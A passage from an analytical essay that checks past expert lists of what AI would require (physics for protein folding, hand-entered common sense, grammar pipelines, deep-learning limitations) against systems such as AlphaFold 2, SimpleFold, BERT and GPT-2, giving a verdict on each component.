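Jumper and colleagues reran the contest proteins with fewer sequence databases and scored the results from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. Removing either of two large databases, which include sequences from soil and seawater, lowered the average score by less than 1 point. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

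Accuracy falls sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and it improves little beyond 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape and can then refine it mostly without one. If so, evolutionary data takes the place of what the 2012 list called search.

The triangle updates show how much the result of an ablation depends on how researchers do it. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2. They skipped all the triangle updates in a growing number of layers, starting from the first. Accuracy dropped suddenly at around layer 30, so the trained network clearly relies on these updates.

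But a network trained without them from the start might have learned another way. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks with triangle multiplication but no triangle attention in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*. The largest matched the standard design's accuracy with a third less training time. A network whose main part had no pair updates did worse. On antibody-target complexes, it succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 23% for the other two designs.

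Khire and colleagues also checked whether the updates work as their designers intended. They estimated distances from the pair table at each layer and measured how badly these broke the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. The violations rose and fell twice instead of shrinking steadily. A component can therefore help for reasons other than the one its designers had in mind.

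### What later systems left out

ESMFold, from Meta, replaced the alignment with a protein language model, a network that learns to predict missing amino acids in a vast number of protein sequences, much as a text model learns to predict missing words. ESMFold needs only the target protein's sequence as input, though it keeps the pair table and triangle updates.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went much further by dropping the pair table and the triangle updates. It also takes its information about the sequence from a language model, but it is built from ordinary transformer blocks, the general-purpose parts found in text and image models. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a structure. AlphaFold 2's structure module guarantees that rotating a protein changes only its orientation, whereas SimpleFold has to learn this from training examples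 that its developers rotated at random.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on two sets of proteins. The table gives the average TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures with a score above 0.5 generally have the same overall fold.

| System | What it leaves out | 183 recent proteins (CAMEO22) | 70 harder proteins (CASP14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | – | 0.863 | 0.845 |
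| ESMFold | Alignments | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | Alignments, pair table, triangle updates and built-in symmetry | 0.837 | 0.720 |

On the easier set, dropping all these parts reduces performance very little. On the harder set, both newer systems do much worse than AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold does slightly better than ESMFold. This suggests that the loss comes from giving up alignments rather than the specialised modules. The comparison is rough, because SimpleFold was also trained on far more structures.

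ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May 2026, may close the gap. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, it succeeded on 50% of antibody complexes from single sequences, while AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47% with alignments. However, an antibody and its target do not evolve together over millions of years as the parts of one protein do, so alignments help less with these complexes. The result therefore doesn't show that ESMFold2 matches AlphaFold 2 on hard single proteins.

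AlphaFold 3 kept alignments but reduced their role, processing them in 4 blocks instead of 48. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. They replaced the structure module with one that works directly on atom coordinates, and dropped the rigid triangles and the symmetry built around them. The new system was at least as accurate overall, and they describe it as substantially better at protein complexes than the version of AlphaFold 2 made for them. Other changes may account for the improvement, but high accuracy doesn't require the built-in symmetry.

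### Needs that change with data and scale

The specialised modules and the built-in symmetry are good examples of "needed at first". Jumper and colleagues say that their geometric design helped the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data" in the archive. When examples are scarce, the designer has to supply knowledge that the network could otherwise learn for itself. Whether a component is needed therefore depends on the resources available, as it did for the lookup tables discussed earlier. A system trained on about 160,000 measured structures may need a component that it can do without when it has nine million structures to learn from.

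SimpleFold also improves with size. Its average score on the harder proteins rises from 0.611 with 100 million parameters to 0.720 with 3 billion, though the largest version also had more training data.

But SimpleFold's nine million training structures are nearly all predictions, many of them made by AlphaFold 2. It learned from a system that had the parts it leaves out, just as some chess networks that play without search learned from programs that use it. SimpleFold shows that a system no longer needs these parts, but it does not show whether anyone could have solved the problem without them in 2020. A forecaster who said the problem required specialised modules might have been right about the first solution.

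Every system here has used the archive. AlphaFold 2 learned from it directly, and SimpleFold learned from it both directly and through AlphaFold 2's predictions. Every system has also used large collections of sequences. One database used for AlphaFold 2's alignments covers 2.2 billion sequences. Replacing alignments with a language model only changes when the system uses sequence data, because the language model must first be trained on it. ESMFold2's language model was trained on roughly 2.8 billion sequences, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Biohub releases a world model of protein biology* (2026).

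Dill and MacCallum credited part of the progress between 1994 and 2002 to the archive's growth from about 1,600 structures to 19,000. They expected future progress to depend on relying on the archive less, which may have been a mistake.

### Whether the networks learned physics

AlphaFold 2's builders did not program an energy function into the network. Khire and colleagues describe two views of how it works. In one, the network recognises a kind of fold from evolutionary data and then makes small geometric corrections. In the other, it has learned something like an energy function.

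The second view draws on a 2022 experiment by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence without an alignment, along with a candidate structure as a template. Some candidates were nearly right and others badly wrong. If AlphaFold 2 could evaluate structures only by comparing related sequences, its confidence should have had little relation to the candidates' accuracy.

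AlphaFold 2's confidence closely tracked the quality of the candidate structures. In a test on 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, a score based on that confidence had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Rosetta, a leading program with a hand-designed energy function, reached 0.760. AlphaFold 2 also beat the specialised ranking methods entered in the 2020 contest, on proteins whose structures it could not have seen in training.

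But when AlphaFold 2 had neither an alignment nor a candidate structure, its predictions for the 133 proteins were poor, with an average TM-score of about 0.41. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned an energy function and used alignments to find the right region to search. If so, the energy function on the physics list emerged as AlphaFold 2 learned to predict structures, and evolutionary data replaced another item on the list.

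A good ranking could also come from knowing what natural proteins usually look like. Changing a network's internal activity gives a better idea of what it uses. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activity of three networks that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. They shifted the activity along this direction without changing the sequence. When they shifted two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, the predicted structure often changed into a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångström apart. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

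The researchers did the same for hydrophobicity, the tendency of some amino acids to avoid water. They made the water-avoiding side of a helix look water-friendly to the networks, and vice versa. The side that had been hydrophobic became more exposed in all three networks, by 24 to 43 percentage points. This meets the standard for "co-emerged", because an intervention shows that the networks use the information. But it doesn't show that they calculate energies, since a network could also learn from examples that opposite charges tend to sit close together.

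A real energy function should still work when a molecule changes in a way that never arose in evolution. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on four systems that predict how a protein binds a small molecule, including AlphaFold 3. One test used ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells and fits into a pocket in the protein CDK2. The researchers replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of what had held ATP in place, including several positive charges, but all four systems still placed ATP in the pocket.

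The researchers then filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have left no room for ATP. Two systems still placed ATP entirely inside the pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. In a wider test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original position in more than half of the cases it had first got right, however the researchers disrupted the pocket.

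Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so some of the small molecules might really have stayed in place. Overlapping atoms are a clearer failure, since no real structure could have them. The systems did show some sensitivity to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues gradually removed a sugar's ability to form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 slowly moved the sugar out of its pocket, and another system, Chai-1, moved it at the first change.

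These results don't directly contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov's, because they concern a different task and mostly different networks. The archive also has far fewer examples of each small molecule than of common protein folds. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy on protein–ligand complexes depends strongly on how closely they resemble the training data. Most plausibly, the networks have learned regularities that reflect physics and work well for natural proteins, but not a general energy function that covers any arrangement of atoms. Similarly, KataGo's judgement of which groups are alive works in ordinary games but fails on groups that form rings.

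A fairer test of AlphaFold 2 would use single proteins. Researchers could choose mutations that laboratory work has shown to destroy a protein's shape, and see whether the network's confidence score drops.

### Why prediction did not explain folding

Dill and MacCallum divided the protein-folding problem into three parts: how physical forces determine a protein's shape, how the chain folds into that shape so fast, and how to predict the shape by computer. AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction problem for most single proteins without first solving the other two.

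It produces 192 intermediate structures, one for each block in each of its four passes. These show the order in which the network improves its estimate, though they can look like a film of a protein folding. The two stages that Lu and colleagues found, with chemical information first and distances later, are also stages of a computation.

Researchers may still need better force fields and a theory of folding to predict how proteins move and clump together. The verdicts below apply only to predicting the shape of single proteins.

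### Verdicts on the protein list

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built energy function | Bypassed | A force field tidied AlphaFold 2's structures without making them more accurate |
| Use of charge and hydrophobicity | Co-emerged | Changing these signals inside three networks changed the predicted shapes as physics would suggest |
| General energy function, learned | Undecided | AlphaFold 2 ranks candidate structures well, but related systems ignore drastic changes to binding pockets |
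| Search through many candidate shapes | Bypassed | AlphaFold 2 refines one estimate, with alignments to guide it |
| Knowledge of folding pathways | Bypassed | Nobody supplied any, and the intermediate structures are not a folding pathway |
| Templates | Bypassed | Some of the five networks in AlphaFold 2 never used them, though all learned from the archive |
| Covariation, through alignments | Needed for hard proteins, needed at first for easier ones | ESMFold and SimpleFold come close to AlphaFold 2 only on the easier set |
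| Large sequence databases | Needed | Every system uses them, through alignments or a language model |
| Archive of solved structures | Needed | Every system learned from it, directly or through another system's predictions |
| Pair table and triangle updates | Needed at first, and unlisted | SimpleFold works without them, but learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions |
| Built-in rotational symmetry | Needed at first, and unlisted | AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold dropped it |

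## Language, grammar and common sense

AlphaFold 2 did not need most of the physics list because evolution had left the relevant clues in the protein sequences. Experts on language mostly doubted that text held similar clues to common sense. People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so it seemed that somebody would have to supply that knowledge separately.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

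In 1949 Warren Weaver, one of the first people to propose machine translation, suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, answered with a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "the box was in the pen". Readers immediately take "pen" to mean a playpen, because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

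Colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so. Bar-Hillel thought Weaver's method worked only for readers who were already intelligent.

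Bar-Hillel (1962) forecast that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's work, even for scientific texts. The forecast combines the claim that good translation requires knowledge of the world with the claim that no machine can have that knowledge. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### The classical pipeline and hand-entered common sense

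Engineers traditionally divided language processing into a series of steps, the classical pipeline, which amounted to a checklist of what the task required. Each step used the results of earlier ones. A program labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out how the words formed phrases and which words depended on which. It also identified names, who did what to whom (semantic roles), and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference).

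In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that such programs mainly lacked knowledge. One of their examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" refers to the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," "it" would refer to the window. A program can't tell which is meant from the grammar alone. A researcher could add the facts needed for one page of text, but the next page would require more.

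They did not think a program could acquire these facts by learning, because a program that knows little learns slowly. They proposed entering common sense by hand until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. They estimated that this would take under a million entries, two centuries of work by one person (or a decade for a team) and $50 million. The wishes they rejected included "If only our neural net were big enough."

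Lenat had started this project, Cyc, in 1984. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had written roughly a million rules, such as "you have to be awake to eat." Textbooks and encyclopedias are unlikely to contain such rules, since readers would find them confusing or insulting. Lenat also held that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve the ambiguity in sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat still doubted that programs built by machine learning could hold long conversations that people would rely on for decisions involving human life.

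### The lists of 2011 to 2020

In 2011, the AI researcher Hector Levesque turned the argument into a test, which Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Levesque expected that a program would have to use common sense to get such sentences right.

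Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, wrote a broader list:

- causal models of the world, rather than mere pattern recognition
- intuitive theories of physics and psychology
- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts
- learning to learn, which lets people pick up new tasks quickly

In February 2020, after GPT-2 and shortly before GPT-3, Marcus (2020) called in *The Next Decade in AI* for a hybrid architecture that combines neural networks with operations on symbols, as well as reasoning, cognitive models and large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal. Fluent text alone is not a fair test of this list or of the one by Lake and colleagues, because Marcus presented his as a route to more robust AI and theirs described machines that learn and think like people.

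Later that year, in *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system cannot learn what words mean from training on text alone, because it must connect them to something outside language.

### Pre-training, instruction tuning and human preferences

A language model's prediction of the next token takes the form of a probability for every possible token. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

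−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token that actually comes at position *t*. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds about 0.7 to the sum. If the model gave it one in a hundred, it adds 4.6.

Many kinds of knowledge reduce this number. A model better predicts what follows "the keys to the cabinet" if it has learned that the verb agrees with "keys", and what follows a geography question if it has learned the answer. The developers don't have to decide which facts or rules the model should learn.

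This also suggests why the argument that text leaves out common sense was wrong. Few people write that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens. But people do write about boxes in playpens and cupboards, and hardly ever about boxes in fountain pens, so the text reflects the fact without stating it. Text can also distort such facts. In Bender and Koller's example, writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs, so counting words would give a poor idea of how common four-legged dogs are.

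Bar-Hillel was probably right that the words around "pen" are not enough to settle its meaning for a reader without background knowledge. But training on a huge amount of other text can supply much of that knowledge, a possibility he did not address in his 1960 argument. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) notes that models trained on text alone have acquired a surprising amount of factual knowledge. These models also generate guesses where they lack the facts, so they are less reliable than the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel had in mind.

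A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering the person who wrote it. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a message from someone who was being chased by a bear, had only some sticks, and wanted to know what to do. GPT-2 continued the message with "You're not going to get away with this!", which could be the next line of a story but doesn't help the person.

Developers use two further kinds of training to make models more helpful. In instruction tuning, they show the model many requests with good responses and train it to predict the responses. In training on human preferences, people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second network learns to give each response a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is approximately

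1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. It usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, much as AlphaStar's training penalised departures from human play.

Neither method appears in any of the lists up to Marcus's. Bender and Koller came closest, because they thought a system might learn some meaning from dialogues labeled by whether the communication succeeded. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) similarly describe preference training as a signal about communicative success that plain text lacks.

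Instruction tuning and preference training clearly help, but whether useful conversation requires them remains undecided. According to Cheng and Cotterell, the most capable models now routinely go through such training. But a good prompt can achieve some of the same effect. When Bender and Koller rewrote the bear message as a story in which a survivalist begins to give advice, GPT-2 offered advice, though it was bad. With a much stronger pre-trained model, a prompt of this kind might be enough for many purposes.

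### The classical pipeline inside BERT

BERT, a language model from Google, has no separate modules for parsing or coreference. Google trained it on 3.3 billion words to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether the model had learned information about traditional steps like these anyway.

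They froze BERT's parameters so that it could not adapt to the test, then trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only BERT's activity for the word or phrase it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

The main version of BERT has 24 layers, and Tenney and colleagues located the information in two ways. In one, the probe learned how much weight *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> to give each layer ℓ, and the researchers calculated the average layer, Σ ℓ × *s*<sub>ℓ</sub>. In the other, they trained a series of probes that could each see one more layer than the last. If adding layer ℓ improved the score by Δ<sub>ℓ</sub>, the expected layer for the task was

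Σ ℓ × Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> / Σ Δ<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles, then coreference. A 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order. But the two measures placed the information at different depths in the network. For many tasks, scores improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the probes gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can get right from shallow statistics.

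BERT did not always follow the order on individual sentences. In a baseball report saying that a player "smoked toronto", its early layers represented Toronto as a city. Later layers represented it as a team, after the network had identified Toronto as the object of "smoked". In a traditional pipeline, each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake tends to affect later ones.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but it also found that information about parts of speech was spread across more layers than the peak in performance suggested. Tenney and colleagues had already found that some kinds of information about meaning were spread over nearly the whole network.

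*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the more basic objection that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. The tasks may also appear in this order simply because they need different amounts of context, not because each step uses the result of the one before. In the 12-layer model, a probe could identify 89% of parts of speech before the network had used any context, whereas coreference often links words that are far apart.

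Tenney and colleagues did not intervene on the network as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, so the evidence that grammatical information co-emerged is weak. BERT also fills in missing words rather than writing text, so the result is only indirect evidence about GPT-2. It is clearer that the pipeline design was unnecessary, because GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences without separate modules for these steps.

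### How Winograd schemas fell

Levesque designed the schemas to defeat shortcuts. A schema is unsuitable if its words give the answer away. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a clue that does not depend on the changed word, such as which noun comes last, gives the right answer only half the time.

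For years programs did little better than guessing. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 related pronoun questions. In May 2019, a pre-trained language model with further training on similar problems scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%, both without a hand-written body of common sense. People score about 95%.

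Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the test had not shown what its creators hoped it would. They include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the challenge, and Marcus, who has long criticised language models.

Some schemas broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose correctly from word associations alone. An analysis in 2018 found 37 such sentences among the 273. However, a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these sentences explain little of the 90%.

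Other researchers found further problems, including lax scoring and knowledge that leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often could not give the right reason, or even pick it from a list.

Even a perfect set of schemas would have covered only a small part of common sense. Levesque's colleagues had believed that a system able to use the knowledge in the schemas would also know much more, which was a diagnostic claim like Hofstadter's about chess. By 2011 Hofstadter was more cautious, and warned Davis in an email that researchers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher said that a smart graduate student could probably solve them, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system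 to do much better than chance.

It is unclear how much common sense the models of 2019 had, though they may have learned a good deal of it along with the shortcuts. Still, a program could do well on sentences that Lenat thought statistics could not resolve, and nobody had to enter a million rules by hand first.

### Fluency without sound advice

GPT-2 is the clearest example of a model that wrote fluent, grammatical text but reasoned badly. In one version of Bender and Koller's bear story, it advised the victim to punch the bear with a stick and "run faster to the store". They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller suspected that no pure language model could do such sums, but larger models soon could.

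In Mahowald and colleagues' terms, GPT-2 had much formal competence but little functional competence. They support the distinction with evidence from the brain. *Large Language Models* (2023) explains that people with aphasia can have trouble with grammar and still solve logic puzzles, compose music and reason about what others are thinking. GPT-2 was roughly the reverse, since it handled grammar well but reasoned poorly.

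*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different brain mechanisms without having developed separately. The objection is fair against a theory of how people acquire language, but it matters less for scoring the checklists. If a model writes grammatical text but reasons badly, writing grammatical text doesn't require good reasoning, whatever is true of people.

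The distinction has also added an item to the lists of what AI might require. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses the proposal that models might reason better if separate mechanisms handled language and thought, as in the brain. Given the record of other modular designs, such as the StarCraft bots, it shouldn't be assumed that builders will have to create this separation by hand.

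### Whether a system can learn meaning from text

Bender and Koller's argument has three premises:

1. Meaning links linguistic forms to something outside language, in particular to what speakers intend to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover that intent.
2. A language model learns only by predicting forms, such as the words in a text.
3. Forms alone do not contain enough information to learn the link.

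They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages in English between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies but never sees anything they talk about. When it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them, it manages small talk, but it can only offer vague compliments when asked about a new design for a coconut catapult. It has nothing useful to suggest when the other person is attacked by a bear and needs a weapon.

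Bender and Koller expected that a system trained on text could make convincing small talk. Most games in Jones and Bergen's test consisted of small talk, so GPT-4.5's success there is consistent with their prediction, though it counts against the view that passing for a person requires understanding meaning.

Some replies dispute the definition of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. The paper argues that if meaning includes sense, language models may represent some of it. This narrows Bender and Koller's conclusion but does not refute their claims about reference and intent.

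The second premise was true of GPT-2 but isn't true of most current assistants. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover systems trained on data that goes beyond form, and preference training supplies such data. They acknowledge that ordinary computer code may also contain some, because programmers often include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Their argument therefore applies to models trained only on form, not to language models in general.

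Most of the recent debate concerns the third premise. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that language models do not understand language as human speakers do, but denies that this settles whether their words refer to anything. A model could learn nothing about the world from random marks, but real text is different because people produced it while talking about the world.

Experiments on how models represent words and images make this reply more concrete. Models represent both as lists of numbers, and similar things get similar lists. If cats are closer to dogs than to trucks in both a text model and an image model, one could match words with pictures by comparing the patterns of similarity in the two models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that did this without any labelled pairs. It sorted images into ten categories with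 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

This resembles another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs. They thought it could not answer questions about what a photograph shows, because nothing in its training connected the text to the photographs. The matching experiment suggests that the connection can be partly recovered from structure alone. But it used only ten categories, and a program designed for the purpose did the matching. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared structure may come from the human conditions under which people produced all the data. That would matter for claims about meaning in general, but not much for matching words to human photographs.

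Cheng and Cotterell give a mathematical argument on the other side. Let *M* be what the speaker means, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance is

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove. The larger the total, the lower the best possible chance of recovering the meaning from the utterance alone, and no amount of training text can raise that limit. They use an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to ask a coworker to bring one. If the shout were equally likely to be a request or a warning, someone who heard only the word could guess the meaning correctly at most 50% of the time.

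The proof doesn't establish how much this limits language models in practice. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot usually receives that conversation. A person who read only the word "Slab!" on a slip of paper would face the same limit. The result shows that the words of one utterance often don't determine what the speaker meant, which is a weaker claim than saying that a system trained on text can't learn what words mean.

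*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. Part of the difficulty is that success at a task may not be evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Bar-Hillel had assumed that good translation does require it. Bender and Koller's reply makes understanding less useful to forecasters as a checklist item, since a system might do the task without it.

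### Verdicts on the language lists

These verdicts apply to fluent text unless a row mentions useful conversation, for which the standard is less exact.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense entered by hand | Bypassed | Language models learned from text instead |
| Common sense, for grammatical text | Bypassed | GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that gave absurd advice |
| Knowledge of the world, for useful conversation | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | Models learn many facts from text, but Winograd scores overstated their common sense |
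| Separate modules for the classical pipeline | Bypassed | GPT-2 had none |
| Grammatical information from the pipeline | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | Probes can read it from BERT, but no intervention shows how BERT uses it |
| Causal models, intuitive theories, compositionality and learning to learn | Undecided | Lake and colleagues listed them for human-like learning, which fluent text does not test |
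| Hybrid architecture | Bypassed | GPT-2 and GPT-3 are neural networks without a symbolic part, though Marcus's aim was robustness |
| Explicit knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models | Undecided | These were also meant for robustness |
| A link between words and the world | Bypassed for fluent text, undecided for useful conversation | GPT-2 learned from text alone, while current assistants also learn from human preferences |
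| Predicting text at very large scale | Needed, and unlisted | Every fluent general-purpose system learned this way |
| Instruction tuning and preference training, for useful conversation | Undecided, and mostly unlisted | Leading systems use them, but prompts can do part of the same work |

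## Forty limitations of deep learning named in 2019 and 2020, scored in 2026

Most of the checklists so far came from one or two writers with a particular task in mind. Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled a much broader one by asking 25 experts what was missing from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Deep limitations?* (Cremer, 2021) lists 40 limitations they named in interviews in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3 appeared.

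The experts were judging deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer defined as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work.

### Trust in scale and the case for missing insights

Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The other ten came from psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer chose them for variety, not as a representative sample, and did not try to measure how common each view was. Some items may be one person's opinion, so an item that looks wrong today isn't necessarily a mistake by the field.

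All the experts thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about how far it could go. The optimists were impressed that networks find useful ways to represent the world without built-in human knowledge. They expected that more data and computation might bring new skills such as reasoning and planning. One thought existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". Another expected incremental progress, such as training networks on code from GitHub, to lead to superintelligence.

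The pessimists expected that researchers would need new ideas before networks could generalise well, reason or master language. They considered scaling infeasible or inefficient because networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. One called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts".

The pessimists mostly made build-first claims. Where they saw a missing insight, the optimists thought either that deep learning would produce the required item anyway (co-emerged) or that intelligence didn't require it (bypassed).

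One pessimist argued that deep learning suits only well-defined tasks with large amounts of labelled data. Pre-training had already weakened this argument, because the next word in any text can serve as a label. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the deep learning of 2010 to 2016 as partly a search for a way to use unlabelled data, which is most data.

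Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- **Abstraction:** do networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation:** is their success on new examples a reason for optimism?
- **Causal models:** is it necessary, possible and feasible for deep learning to build compressed models that explain the environment?
- **Planning:** will a complex enough environment lead a network to develop long-term, hierarchical planning?
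- **Intervention:** will deep learning support, and require, learning by acting in a real environment?

Leech and colleagues add whether deep learning can learn from just a few examples, as people do.

### What can be scored

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone turned the limitations into milestones, meaning abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. The tables in that paper and its journal version, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), each have 34 entries rather than 40. Cremer and Whittlestone may have merged some overlapping items.

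The list still has much overlap because it keeps each expert's preferred wording. "Continual learning", "learning from dynamic data" and "reinterpretation" (revising what one has learned without retraining from scratch) could all be the same problem. A total score out of 34 would then count it three times, so it makes more sense to look at individual items.

The verdicts also need adjusting, because an item can be judged needed or bypassed only for a task that some system has done, and there is no agreed test for high-level machine intelligence. One can still ask whether deep learning has acquired an ability, and whether developers had to work on it separately. An ability that co-emerged counts against the pessimists, and an ability that is still missing leaves the question open.

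### Grammar, reading and images

Grammar is the easiest item to score, since GPT-2 was already writing grammatical sentences while Cremer was conducting the interviews. Its inclusion is odd, but the item covers taking sentences apart as well as constructing them, so the expert who named it may have wanted a system that applies explicit rules.

The experts described reading comprehension as following the themes of a long story and the relationships between its characters. Leech and colleagues list high-quality summaries among the skills that appeared in large language models without being a training objective. A good summary requires some of this comprehension, but a model can summarise a famous novel by drawing on what other people have written about it, so an unpublished novel would be a better test.

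Visual question answering means answering open-ended questions about an image. The large models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, could do this, but only after developers gave them a way to take in images and trained them on images as well as text. This need for image training is only weak support for the pessimists, because developers didn't need a separate theory of how to interpret a picture.

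### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

The experts' item on mathematical reasoning covers finding proofs and following logical deductions. In early 2020, AI seemed far from doing either, since GPT-2 could not add three and five. Mathematics also seemed likely to fit Marcus's view that neural networks need to be combined with operations on symbols. The obvious way to add these in mathematics is through formal methods, in which a program writes a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step.

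The first system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, did use formal methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language, after people had translated the problems by hand. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. Some problems took up to three days.

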